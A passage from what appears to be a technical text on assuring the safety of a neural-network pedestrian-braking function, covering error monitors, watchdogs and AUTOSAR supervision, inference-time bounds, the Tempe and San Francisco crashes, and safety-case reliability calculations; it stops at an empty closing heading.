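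On 12,630 test images of German road signs, the first network alone would have been wrong 37.5% of the time. Its meta-classifier held back 85% of those errors and only 16% of the correct answers, a much wider gap than any of the runway monitors achieved. The complete chain gave 64.1% correct answers and 7.9% wrong ones, and rejected 28% of the images. When Aldomà and colleagues forced the chain to answer every time, it was right in 67.3% of cases, so most of the benefit came from refusing to answer.

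The first network was weak, and weak networks make many mistakes that are easy to predict. Terrosi and colleagues' experiment suggests that the 85% might not hold for a better network, because its remaining errors could be harder to recognise from the image. Aldomà and colleagues point out that their method also works with more accurate networks, but developers would have to measure the misses again for each one. Even after the rejections, 11% of the answers the chain gave were wrong.

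Collecting enough misses to test the monitor also gets harder as the network improves. If the network misses one pedestrian in 10,000, developers have to test it on about three million pedestrians to collect 300 misses. If the monitor flags 270 of these, they can estimate its success rate at 90%, give or take about three percentage points. The estimate applies only to that version of the network and to conditions like those of the test. If only a handful of the 300 people were carrying something large, it is also weak evidence of how the monitor would perform outside the furniture shop.

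## Whether the system can react in time and reach a safe state

Detecting a failure prevents a collision only if the vehicle can still stop in time. Suppose the program running the braking network freezes as the pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead. The watchdog expires after three frame periods, or 150 milliseconds. Safety control takes 10 milliseconds to choose a controlled stop, and the brakes need another 200 to build up pressure. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels 7.2 metres in these 360 milliseconds. Braking at 6 m/s² takes about 33.3 metres more, for a total of 40.5 metres, so the vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h.

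This calculation assumes that the brakes do nothing until they reach full pressure. If the braking force rises steadily over the 200 milliseconds, the vehicle stops after 38.5 metres, just short of the pedestrian. However, the calculation also ignores the age of the last good output. If the network takes 40 milliseconds per image, the pedestrian may have stepped out just after the camera took the last image the network finished processing, which adds 0.8 metres. With margins this small, developers have to measure each delay on the actual vehicle.

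ISO 26262 compares the reaction time with the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time between a fault and the hazardous event it would cause if nothing reacted. Törngren and colleagues treat a hazardous event as a state that may lead to harm, so it comes before the crash itself. The vehicle would reach the pedestrian after two seconds but has to start braking much earlier, so a sensible choice for the hazardous event is the last moment at which braking can still prevent a collision. If the vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², it has 6.7 metres to spare, which it covers in 333 milliseconds. At the full 8 m/s², it has 15 metres, or 750 milliseconds. A reaction that takes 360 milliseconds is therefore slightly too slow for braking at 6 m/s² but fast enough at 8 m/s².

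### Three kinds of watchdog

Detection takes up 150 of the 360 milliseconds, and how much a watchdog can detect in that time depends on its type. AUTOSAR, a partnership of car makers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software, requires support for three types in its *Requirements on Health Monitoring* (2025).

A simple watchdog counts down, and the program has to restart the countdown before it reaches zero. If the program crashes, the restarts stop and the watchdog triggers a reaction. But the watchdog doesn't detect a faulty program that skips the network and still restarts the countdown every five milliseconds.

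A windowed watchdog also rejects signals that arrive too early. If it accepts a signal only 40 to 60 milliseconds after the previous one, it catches a program that signals early because it skipped the network. It would still miss a program stuck in a loop that sends a signal every 50 milliseconds.

A question-and-answer watchdog, like the monitoring chip in E-Gas, makes the processor calculate answers to its questions. Texas Instruments (2020) describes one in its TPS6593-Q1 chip. The processor performs a fixed series of arithmetic operations on each question and returns the result as four bytes, in the right order and at the right time. Texas Instruments' *Watchdog Sequence Events and Status Updates* describes a similar watchdog with two time windows, which records a failure if all four bytes are correct but arrive in the first window.

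That watchdog adds one to a counter after each failure and subtracts one after each success, so it tolerates occasional failures but can also miss a regular fault. If a program fails every second time, the counter only moves between zero and one and never triggers a reaction set to start at four.

A watchdog also needs its own clock. If it shares the processor's clock and that clock stops, the watchdog stops too. AUTOSAR therefore describes systems that add an external watchdog to the one inside the processor.

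### Checkpoints in the software

One signal from a processor reveals little about the programs running on it. Developers of automotive software therefore place checkpoints in the code, and each program reports when it reaches one. In AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020), a software manager uses these reports to decide whether the hardware watchdog should keep receiving its signal. AUTOSAR calls these checks "supervision", but they cover the timing and order of program steps, not whether a prediction is trustworthy.

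Alive supervision counts how often a program reaches a checkpoint in a given period. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Health Monitoring* (2024) defines an expected number E and a permitted deviation in each direction, so the count n must satisfy

E − m₁ ≤ n ≤ E + m₂

For the braking network, E might be 20 results per second, with a deviation of one either way. This check is too slow to protect the pedestrian. If the network stops near the end of a period in which it has already produced 19 results, that period still passes the check, and the manager detects the failure only at the end of the next one. By then the vehicle has travelled more than 20 metres since the network stopped.

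Deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints, such as the arrival of an image and the completion of the prediction. It detects steps that finish too early, too late or never. Program-flow supervision, which AUTOSAR calls logical supervision, checks the order of the checkpoints. It would detect a program that sent a brake request without running the input check first.

| Mechanism | A fault it catches | A fault it can miss |
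|---|---|---|
| Simple watchdog | The program has crashed | The program skips the network and signals too often |
| Windowed watchdog | The program signals too often | A stuck program signals at the right interval |
| Question-and-answer watchdog | A stuck program cannot calculate the answers | The network has stopped, but the program that answers still runs |
| Alive supervision | The network has stopped while other programs run | One result is late, but the count stays within its limits |
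| Deadline supervision | One result is late | The program skips the input check but finishes on time |
| Program-flow supervision | The program skips the input check | A calculation between two checkpoints is wrong |

With a single checkpoint at the start of a program, the manager can detect only whether the program starts at the right intervals. Checkpoints at every branch let it detect more, but AUTOSAR warns that they make the configuration large and complex.

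When the network misses the pedestrian behind the cardboard, it still passes all six checks, because they test only whether the program ran as intended.

### Monitoring the manager

The manager can fail too. In AUTOSAR's design, it regularly sets a counter, and a separate driver program lowers the counter each time it signals the hardware watchdog. If the manager stops, the counter reaches zero, the driver stops signalling and the watchdog resets the processor. These steps delay the reset. If the counter starts at three, the driver signals every 20 milliseconds and the watchdog waits another 50, the reset may come 110 milliseconds after the manager's last update.

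A manager that keeps running but evaluates the reports wrongly is more dangerous, because it may continue to set the counter. AUTOSAR suggests placing checkpoints inside the manager. Eclipse S-CORE's *Health Monitor*, part of an open-source vehicle platform, offers the same three supervisions. Another program monitors the Health Monitor as the outermost check, but it uses only alive supervision, which is one of the least thorough kinds.

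A configuration mistake can disable the checks even when the code has no faults. According to AUTOSAR, if no supervision is active in an operating mode, the watchdog manager finds no failures and can keep the watchdog from timing out. Developers who add a driving mode and forget to configure its checks would therefore see no alarm.

### Why inference time varies

A watchdog with a shorter timeout would reduce the distance travelled before it reacts, but it would also react to small, harmless delays. How short the timeout can be depends on how much the network's running time varies. Most networks perform nearly the same calculations for every image, so their running time varies mainly because they share the computer with other programs.

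*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) compares running an image classifier on the main processor and on a graphics processor (GPU). On the main processor, inference took 14.5 milliseconds when nothing else was running and 73.7 at 75% processor load. With that delay, the braking vehicle would miss its 50-millisecond deadline on a typical frame. On the GPU, inference time stayed at about 10.6 milliseconds because the load was on the main processor. The classifier's answers hardly changed under any condition, so testing only accuracy would not have revealed the delay.

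A GPU doesn't remove unpredictable delays, because the main processor usually still controls it. The main processor detects that an image has arrived, submits the calculation, waits for the result and passes it on, and the operating system can delay each of these steps. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) moved the whole loop onto the GPU. In a test that sent images from a 60 Hz camera to a display, the variation in total delay fell from 4.83 to 0.66 milliseconds, and the part caused by software fell from 1.70 to 0.01 milliseconds.

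These measured variations do not rule out a longer delay. The design also affects how the vehicle can stop the program, because the GPU program checks for a stop request from the main processor only once per loop. If the program hangs in the middle of a loop, it never reaches that check, so the vehicle still needs an independent way to stop it or ignore its output.

Other programs on the same GPU cause delays as well. This matters for redundancy with voting, where running several networks on one GPU is cheaper than buying several computers. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, examined ways to divide NVIDIA's GPUs between programs. Multi-Instance GPU separates both the computing units and the memory and provides a high level of isolation, but only some GPUs support it. Green Contexts, which also work on small onboard computers,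 reserve computing units for each program but leave the memory shared, so one network can still slow down another by using the memory heavily.

The smallest computer tested, the Jetson Orin Nano, has eight GPU computing units, and each partition (Green Context) needs at least four. It can therefore hold only two separate partitions, so three voting networks cannot each have their own.

Martín and colleagues also determined the fastest rate at which each network could run without missing a deadline, accepting a rate if three batches of 1,000 inferences produced no late result. This test is reasonable for comparing isolation methods but would be weak evidence for a safety case. As in the docking example, even 3,000 independent runs without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, which at 20 frames a second could still mean a late result every 50 seconds.

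### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

Engineers traditionally show that a program meets its deadline by calculating its worst-case execution time, a limit that it can never exceed. They analyse every path through the program and add up the longest time the processor could need for each step. The paths through a neural network are fairly simple because the number of multiplications is fixed. The hardware is harder to analyse because the time for each step depends on what other programs have left in the caches and how heavily they are using the memory.

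GPU makers do not publish all the details that timing analysis needs. According to *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026), the analysis is more pessimistic because GPU execution is a black box. For example, a network may normally take 40 milliseconds when engineers can only prove that it finishes within 200. That limit may be correct, but the vehicle cannot use it if a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds.

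A probabilistic bound instead gives a time b and a small probability p such that the execution time X satisfies

P(X > b) < p

Engineers estimate the bound from measurements. They often use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with rare, extreme results such as floods. They choose a threshold t, look only at the runs that took longer, and fit a curve to the amount y by which each run exceeded t. The probability that a run above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is then

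(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ describes how quickly long delays become rare. If ξ is negative, the delay has an upper limit. If ξ is positive, very long delays remain relatively likely. When ξ is zero, the expression becomes e^(−y/σ).

The fitted curve lets engineers estimate delays they have never observed, provided the long runs all follow the same pattern. Two papers from SAFEXPLAIN show how easily this condition fails. In *Detecting Low-Density Mixtures in High-Quantile Tails for pWCET Estimation* (2025), Manau, Vilardell and colleagues give an artificial example in which 99% of the times cluster around 10 and 1% around 20. The mixture passed the usual statistical tests, but one common model gave a bound for rare delays that was more than three times too high, and another gave one that was too low. The low bound is worse because it makes late results look rarer than they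 are.

Their remedy, TailID, sets aside the most extreme measurements, estimates ξ from the remaining long runs, and then adds the extreme ones back in order of size. If adding a measurement moves ξ outside its 99.99% confidence interval, the pattern has probably changed at that point. Engineers can then fit the curve only to the measurements from there on, if there are enough (Manau and colleagues want at least 40).

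They tried this on the NVIDIA Orin, the type of computer used in the docking demonstration. They ran 2,790 random combinations of operations common in AI software, such as matrix multiplication, on its main processor cores. Only 39 combinations passed the initial tests for using extreme value theory. TailID found a consistent pattern in five of these and a change in the other 34. Of those 34, 25 had enough measurements beyond the change to fit a new curve, and nine had too few.

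About 99% of the workloads did not meet the conditions for extreme value theory, although Manau and colleagues describe the initial tests as strict and the combinations were not complete networks. A developer who applies the method to an Orin without checking those conditions may get a bound that looks precise but is unreliable.

The other SAFEXPLAIN paper deals with small samples. Vilardell, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Timing Estimates in Scenarios Under Testing Constraints*, found that with few measurements, uncertainty about where to put the threshold can make extreme value theory unreliable. A method called RESTK, which needs no threshold, gave the best balance between trustworthy and tight bounds. It builds on Markov's inequality, which holds for any execution times with an average E(X):

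P(X ≥ b) ≤ E(X) / b

If a system's average reaction time is 40 milliseconds, Markov's inequality shows that the chance of it taking 400 milliseconds or more is at most 10%. This bound is far too weak to be useful. Applying the inequality to a power of the reaction time gives a tighter one. If the times hardly vary, the sixth power gives about (40/400)⁶, or one in a million. But a few very slow runs dominate the average of a high power, and a small sample may not contain any, so the estimated bound may be too low.

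*Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (Toba, Yano and Azumi, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, in which occasional very long runs make such bounds too pessimistic. It uses functions that level off for large values, so that extreme runs inflate the average less. All these methods still depend on measuring the system under realistic conditions. If nobody tested the network while another program was loading the memory, the estimates will not include the delay this causes.

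### Choosing the timeout

Suppose the developers have shown that one frame in a million arrives too late. At 72,000 frames an hour, that is about one late frame every 14 hours. Late frames can come in bursts, as a monitor's false alarms do, so in the following table the frame after a late one has a one in ten chance of also being late.

| Watchdog expires after | Distance to standstill at 6 m/s² | Distance at 8 m/s² | Average time between needless stops |
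|---|---|---|---|
| One frame period | 38.5 m | 30.2 m | 14 hours |
| Two frame periods | 39.5 m | 31.2 m | 140 hours |
| Three frame periods | 40.5 m | 32.2 m | 1,400 hours |

In the earlier example of rear-end collisions, the vehicle was allowed fewer than one needless emergency stop per 1,000 hours. Only the longest timeout meets that limit, but with that timeout, a vehicle braking at 6 m/s² hits the pedestrian. The designers could have the vehicle brake at 8 m/s², but harder braking gives the driver behind less time to react. They could also have it start slowing gently after two missing frames and brake fully after three.

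### After a missed deadline

The vehicle should normally discard a late result, because old results can pile up. Suppose the network slows to 60 milliseconds per image while the camera still delivers one every 50. If the network processes every image in order, it falls 10 milliseconds further behind with each one. After six seconds its results are a second old, and the vehicle has travelled 20 metres since the camera took the image. The network should skip the waiting images and process the newest.

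A late detection of a pedestrian can still be useful, because someone was in the road when the image was taken, even if that was 300 milliseconds ago. A sensible rule would let a late result start or strengthen braking but never cancel it.

Safety control can hold the last result while it waits for a new one, as it can after a bad value, but the decision and the brakes take up 210 milliseconds of the time available. With the pedestrian 40 metres away, that leaves 540 milliseconds for waiting if the vehicle brakes fully, but only 123 milliseconds, or two frames, if it brakes at 6 m/s². If the pedestrian steps out at 30 metres, only 40 milliseconds remain even with full braking, so the vehicle cannot wait for even one frame.

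If results stay unreliable, the vehicle can degrade, meaning it continues with reduced performance. Slowing from 72 to 54 km/h reduces the total distance in the opening example from 40.5 to 24.2 metres. Törngren and colleagues count temporary degradation as part of normal operation, for instance when sunlight shines directly into the cameras. In Eclipse OpenBSW, another open-source vehicle platform, the reference application of *safeSupervisor* enters a "limp home" state after any safety event, although developers can choose a different reaction.

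Handing over to a backup controller takes milliseconds if the backup is already running and has current data. A human needs much longer. A driver who takes two seconds to look up and find the brake has travelled the full 40 metres by then. A human can therefore take over after a warning about fog ahead, but not when the program freezes with a pedestrian in the road.

A hardware watchdog usually reacts by restarting the processor, which can be dangerous if it does nothing else. If a powerful onboard computer takes ten seconds to restart, the vehicle travels 200 metres without it. The watchdog must therefore also alert safety control, which must run on hardware that the restart does not affect.

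If none of this restores reliable operation, the vehicle has to stop.

### Stopping or continuing

A fail-safe system, such as the hydrogen station, shuts down or stops after a failure. A fail-operational system, such as an aircraft in flight or a driverless car in a tunnel, has to keep working after a failure, at least for a while.

A fail-operational design needs an independent backup and a way to detect which channel has failed. In AUTOSAR's design, a system-wide health monitor can report the failure so that another channel takes over. AUTOSAR recommends making this monitor redundant, because otherwise its failure could disable the whole arrangement.

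A car's backup usually has to work only until the car reaches a safe place. Suppose the main channel and the backup each fail once in 10,000 hours, independently of each other. If the car runs on the backup for ten hours after the main channel fails, the backup has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in that time. Both channels then fail together about once in ten million hours, which is right at the SIL 3 limit. If the car instead stops within a minute, both fail together about once in six billion hours.

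This only holds if the backup was working when the main channel failed, so the system has to test it regularly.

A fail-safe vehicle avoids most of this expense, but it stops more often. A stopped vehicle may be hit from behind, block an ambulance, or strand its passengers. Törngren and colleagues require the backup to take over whenever it is needed and only then. The table of timeouts shows that these two aims conflict when the system has to decide quickly.

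### Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, a Volvo test car under the control of Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h. It then classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path.

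The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to suppress emergency braking for one second because of concerns about false alarms. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the driver was looking at a phone. After that second, braking could no longer prevent the collision, and for that case Uber's design provided only a warning and a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

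During the suppression, the car covered about 19 of the roughly 22 metres that remained. If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the danger, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up pressure, it would still have hit her, but at closer to 40 km/h. No watchdog could have helped, because the program ran on time and did what its designers intended.

The car had another safety layer, Volvo's emergency braking. Uber disabled it whenever the automated system was driving, partly because the radars of the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that an independent layer could have compensated for the main system's error. After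 the crash, Uber removed the one-second suppression, changed its radar's frequency and left Volvo's system switched on.

### San Francisco, 2023

In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

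The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash in a technical report that Cruise published in January 2024. Exponent found that the system had detected a collision but mistaken it for an impact on the taxi's side. Cruise had designed the taxi to pull over out of traffic after such an impact. Pulling over is often a sensible way to reach a minimal-risk condition, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But this taxi had already stopped, which was the safest state available to it, and the fallback manoeuvre made it move again.

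The manoeuvre was unsafe because the system chose it based on an incorrect description of the scene. A backup with flawless steering and brakes would also have dragged the pedestrian if it had received the same description. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software to keep them stationary after a similar crash.

A simpler rule would keep a driverless car still after any contact with a person until a human has checked the surroundings. The car wouldn't have to determine which side was hit, but it would still have to detect the contact and recognise that a person may be involved. If the rule covered every contact, the car wouldn't need to recognise a person, but cars would block traffic after minor bumps.

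## How much a safety case can credit to each layer

A developer has to convince an assessor that each layer of the braking vehicle works, including the standstill rule if it is adopted. The assessor needs to know how many of the network's dangerous errors each layer stops and what evidence supports that figure. Without such evidence, the developer cannot credit a layer in the safety case, even though the layer may save lives.

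### A safety argument for the braking vehicle

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory commissioned Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) to write templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems. Each argument uses reasoning to link factual evidence to claims about the system. One template covers a sensor that uses machine learning and the monitor that guards it.

For the braking vehicle, the main claim might be that it hits a pedestrian less than once in 100 million hours on its approved roads, not counting collisions that braking could not have prevented. The template divides such a claim into three smaller ones: the sensor performs as well as required, the guards detect when it leaves its permitted range of operation, and a recovery action then makes the situation safe again. A "side claim" explains why these three claims are enough, and Bloomfield and colleagues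 consider that explanation the important part of the argument.

One classification has three types of guard. An environment guard checks the surroundings, such as whether there is enough light. A health guard looks for signs of trouble inside the machine learning system, and a behaviour guard checks whether inputs and outputs stay within set bounds. The layers of the braking vehicle roughly fit these types.

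| Layer | What the safety case claims | Evidence | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network (the sensor) | It makes a dangerous error at most once in 1,000 hours | Tests on recorded drives, repeated on the onboard computer | The recorded drives resemble the roads the vehicle will use |
| Redundant model | It detects a stated share of the pedestrians the network misses | Results of both models on the same scenes | The two models miss different people |
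| Supervision component (environment and health guard) | It flags a stated share of the network's errors | Its misses, counted on the errors of this version of the network | The share stays the same when the network improves |
| Input check, diagnosis and watchdog (health guards) | They detect damaged, late or missing data in time | Injected faults and timing measurements | The computer was as busy in the tests as it will be in traffic |
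| Decision function | It never cancels justified braking | A review of its rules and a test of every combination of verdicts | Its designers chose the right response to each combination |
| Safety control (behaviour guard) | It replaces any command that would lead to a collision | A proof or review of its code, and tests of its own sensor | Its sensor detects what the network missed |
| Brakes (recovery) | They stop the vehicle in time | Measured delays and stopping distances | There is still enough room when the alarm comes |

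A safety case has to work for each type of error separately. If the network's program freezes, the case relies mainly on the watchdog and the brakes. For the pedestrian behind the cardboard, nearly all the credit depends on whether safety control's lidar detects the cardboard. A developer who counts layers without tracing each error through them could credit the system with five layers of protection against an error that only one can catch.

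Bloomfield and colleagues use no machine learning in the guards in their example because they need more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, and a learned guard might behave in ways that nobody can verify. The braking vehicle's supervision component does use machine learning, so its row needs particularly good evidence.

The credit a supervision component deserves also depends on which score it uses. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a confidence score that a network learns to output with each prediction. This score can detect unfamiliar surroundings, but it comes from the network it is supposed to check, so they would add another guard. A different score measures how often the network's answer stays the same after small changes to the most influential parts of an image. It can reveal an unstable prediction, but it does not help when the network misjudges an unfamiliar scene the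 same way every time.

The templates also record reasons to doubt a claim, which Bloomfield and colleagues call defeaters. Some are evidence that the claim is false, such as a recorded drive on which the lidar missed a person in a dark raincoat. Others only weaken the support for the claim, such as finding that all the test drives took place in dry weather. Experts at workshops added other examples, including guards that take too long, guards so sensitive that they create new dangers, and a sensor and guard that perform poorly in the same situations.

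The developer can respond to a doubt with more evidence, a simpler guard or a different argument. Often the easiest response is to claim less. If nobody has tested the lidar in heavy rain, the safety case can exclude heavy rain, provided something reliably keeps the vehicle from driving in it.

In the more recent *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from the kinds of reasoning available instead of from the components. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence that a safety case for AI can use. They focus mainly on generative AI and similar systems, whose abilities developers often discover only after training. Where nobody can define the right output, they allow comparative arguments, such as the claim that a system is no worse than the one it replaces, but they acknowledge that these are less conclusive.

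A comparative argument for the braking vehicle might be that it hits fewer pedestrians than human drivers do on the same roads. That would help a city decide whether to admit the vehicle, but it wouldn't help engineers decide whether they can remove the lidar, because it doesn't show how much each layer contributes. The older template works better for that purpose. Lee and colleagues handle frequent updates better, because they link claims to live measurements. If the supervision component began to miss more errors after an update, the claim about it would lose its support immediately rather than at the next scheduled review.

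### Counting the misses

Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the target is at most one preventable collision in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the other layers together miss a share m of the errors, then

10⁻³ × m ≤ 10⁻⁸

The layers may therefore miss at most one error in 100,000. By the same rule as for accident-free driving, the developer has to show that the layers stopped about 300,000 errors without a miss to reach 95% confidence. A single miss would raise the number to about 474,000.

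These errors have to be independent, so if the network overlooks one pedestrian for 40 frames, that counts as one error, not 40. They also have to be representative of the errors that occur on the road, so flipping 300,000 bits would reveal little about errors involving people carrying cardboard.

A better network reduces the number of errors the test needs, but those errors also become rarer.

| The network makes a dangerous error once in | The layers may miss one error in | Errors the layers must stop without a miss | Driving time in which that many errors occur |
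|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 million hours |
| 10,000 hours | 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 million hours |
| 100,000 hours | 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 million hours |

The last column has the same value in every row, which equals the time the developer would have to drive without a collision to support the main claim directly. Dividing the argument into a network and its guards therefore does not reduce the driving required if the developer waits for errors to happen. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles would have to drive day and night for almost three and a half years, with the same version of every component throughout.

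Developers can save time only by producing errors on purpose, usually in simulation. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that simulation can create dangerous situations cheaply and without risk, but that its images may be unrealistic. Road trials are hard to repeat, but they contain surprises that nobody would have thought to simulate. If a developer managed to collect 3,000 varied and realistic errors and the layers stopped them all, the safety case could credit the layers with missing at most one error in 1,000. For a network that errs once in 1,000 hours, this supports a claim of at most one collision in a million hours, which is 100 times the target rate.

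Splitting the task among several layers doesn't avoid the problem either. If the supervision component misses one error in ten, safety control can miss at most one in 10,000 of the errors that reach it. The developer has to measure this on errors that the supervision component has already missed, because these may be harder to detect. Collecting 30,000 of them takes 300,000 errors by the network, the same number as before.

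Engineers can avoid the counting if they can prove that a layer stops every error of a certain type. A correctly programmed range check stops all requests above 8 m/s², however rarely they occur. This is the strongest argument for relying on conventional layers, but it applies only to errors that such a layer can recognise.

### Targets taken from hardware

Car makers know the figure of 10⁻⁸ per hour from ISO 26262, which offers it as a target for random hardware failures that would violate an ASIL D requirement. Such a figure has a clear basis for hardware, because a manufacturer can test thousands of identical relays, which wear out at different times, and calculate a failure rate that also holds for the next batch. It is disputed whether such a figure means anything for a neural network.

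Critics point out that a network doesn't wear out and always gives the same answer to the same image. Its errors are therefore design faults or functional insufficiencies, and a failure rate meant for parts that wear out doesn't apply to them. A rate measured in one city may also be wrong in the next, and retraining changes it again. They conclude that the calculation produces a precise number that no longer applies to the vehicle on the road.

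Supporters can reply that the network's inputs vary, even though it always gives the same answer to the same input. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, describe a widespread view that software behaves randomly only when its inputs are random or its hardware is faulty. Nobody can predict when the next pedestrian will appear or what they will be carrying, so it makes sense to ask how often the network will fail in a given kind of traffic. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise suggest basing the argument on a learned guard's reliability when its correctness cannot be verified.

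A numerical target also divides up a risk that society accepts. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows this with civil aviation's figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems with ten possible catastrophic failures each, each of those 100 failures has to be rarer than one in a billion hours if no catastrophic failure is to be expected in the fleet's lifetime. For 10,000 braking vehicles that each drive 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one preventable collision. For a million vehicles it means 100, so the size of the fleet should affect the target.

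Some standards experts want to go further and give each AI component its own share of the allowed failure rate. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report by a Chinese state news site, describes a planned international standard on AI safety in cars, led jointly by Chinese and US experts. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says that automated driving may fail at most once in 10,000 hours, and that this limit must be divided among the AI subsystems for different scenarios. If perception and planning received equal shares, each could fail at most once in 20,000 hours.

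That limit is 10,000 times looser than 10⁻⁸ per hour. The two figures are hard to compare, because a failure that another layer catches may count towards the Chinese limit but not towards a limit on collisions. Splitting the limit by scenario answers part of the criticism, since a developer would then have to give separate figures for dry roads and heavy rain. But the developer would still need enough errors from each scenario to support the figure for that scenario.

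Numerical targets for learned functions are most useful for working out what the guards must achieve. They are weak evidence that a vehicle has achieved it unless they are stated with the driving conditions and network version they apply to.

### Two failure probabilities

A safety case can multiply the miss rates of two redundant channels only if the channels fail independently, and the evidence on correlated failures gives little reason to assume that they do. If failures were independent, a network and a separate channel that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million.

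For two channels of different design, Littlewood and Rushby use a variant of Eckhardt and Lee's formula:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the channels' failure probabilities, and a covariance replaces the variance in difficulty because different situations may be hard for each channel. The covariance can be negative if one channel does well where the other does badly. But developers usually don't know its value and can't easily estimate it.

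Assuming that layers fail independently can greatly understate how often they fail together. Bloomfield and colleagues give an example of two cameras, each with software that detects 85% of vehicles. Both would miss a vehicle in about 2% of cases if their misses were independent, but in 15% if they always missed the same vehicles. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the true figure depends on conditions such as the weather, and recommend using a worst-case value if possible.

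### A checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplication is justified. It comes from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody expected it to be free of faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might plausibly claim that it has no design faults.

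In their analysis, a system has two channels, either of which can make it safe by itself. Channel A is complex and fails on a given demand with probability p_A. A demand is a situation in which the system must act, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Channel B is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail critically however long it runs. It is imperfect with probability p_B.

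The proof is short.

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails. It can therefore fail only if B is imperfect and A fails.
2. An imperfect B might still work on many demands. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that it fails every time A does.
3. Whether B contains a fault was settled when its developers finished it, and the next pedestrian doesn't change that. If p_A and p_B are known, the events "A fails on this demand" and "B is imperfect" are therefore independent.

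It follows that

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the checker has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

This result doesn't require the two channels' failure rates to be independent, because p_B is the probability that the checker has any critical fault, not a failure rate. For a fleet whose vehicles all carry the same checker, there is a 99% chance that no vehicle ever fails in this way, and a 1% chance that the checker is faulty and the vehicles fail on up to one demand in 1,000. One in 100,000 is an average over these two possibilities, so the failure rate observed on the road would not necessarily match it.

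The bound depends on several assumptions.

- The tests behind p_A have to reflect real operation, with each situation as frequent as it is on the road, and testers must be able to tell reliably whether the network was right. Littlewood and Rushby consider such tests feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands.
- The checker must be perfect with respect to the real danger. A proof that the code meets its specification is strong evidence, but the specification may be wrong.
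- A checker that fails a final test cannot simply be repaired, because the failure destroys the claim of perfection. Its developers have to replace it.
- The channels must not share a cause of failure, such as a sensor or a misunderstood requirement, unless the calculation includes it.

To include common causes, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that both channels fail together:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

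One suggested value for C is 10⁻⁵, borrowed from a limit recommended for British nuclear plants. With this value, the bound in the example doubles to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and improving the channels hardly helps. If p_A and p_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵.

C also allows for assessors' uncertainty about p_A and p_B, since evidence against one channel may lower their opinion of the other. If the network fails a test because its developers misunderstood what counts as a pedestrian, the checker's developers may have made the same mistake. A later method avoids C by multiplying the claimed limits on p_A and p_B and adding the assessor's doubts about each. An assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ has doubts of 5% and 10%, and so can be 85% sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100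 million.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, address another weakness. Testing a checker without a failure may not increase confidence that it is perfect, because a tiny failure probability would explain the same results. They therefore require only "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below a very small number ε. The bound becomes

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

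where p_B is now the probability that the checker is not quasi-perfect. With ε at one in a million and the other values as before, the bound rises only from 1.0 to 1.1 in 100,000. For a reactor that needs its protection system about 100 times in 50 years, Zhao and colleagues suggest that ε could be about 10⁻⁴. A fleet of vehicles that faces a million emergencies would need about 10⁻⁸ for the same 99% chance of never seeing a failure.

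### Applying the result to the braking vehicle

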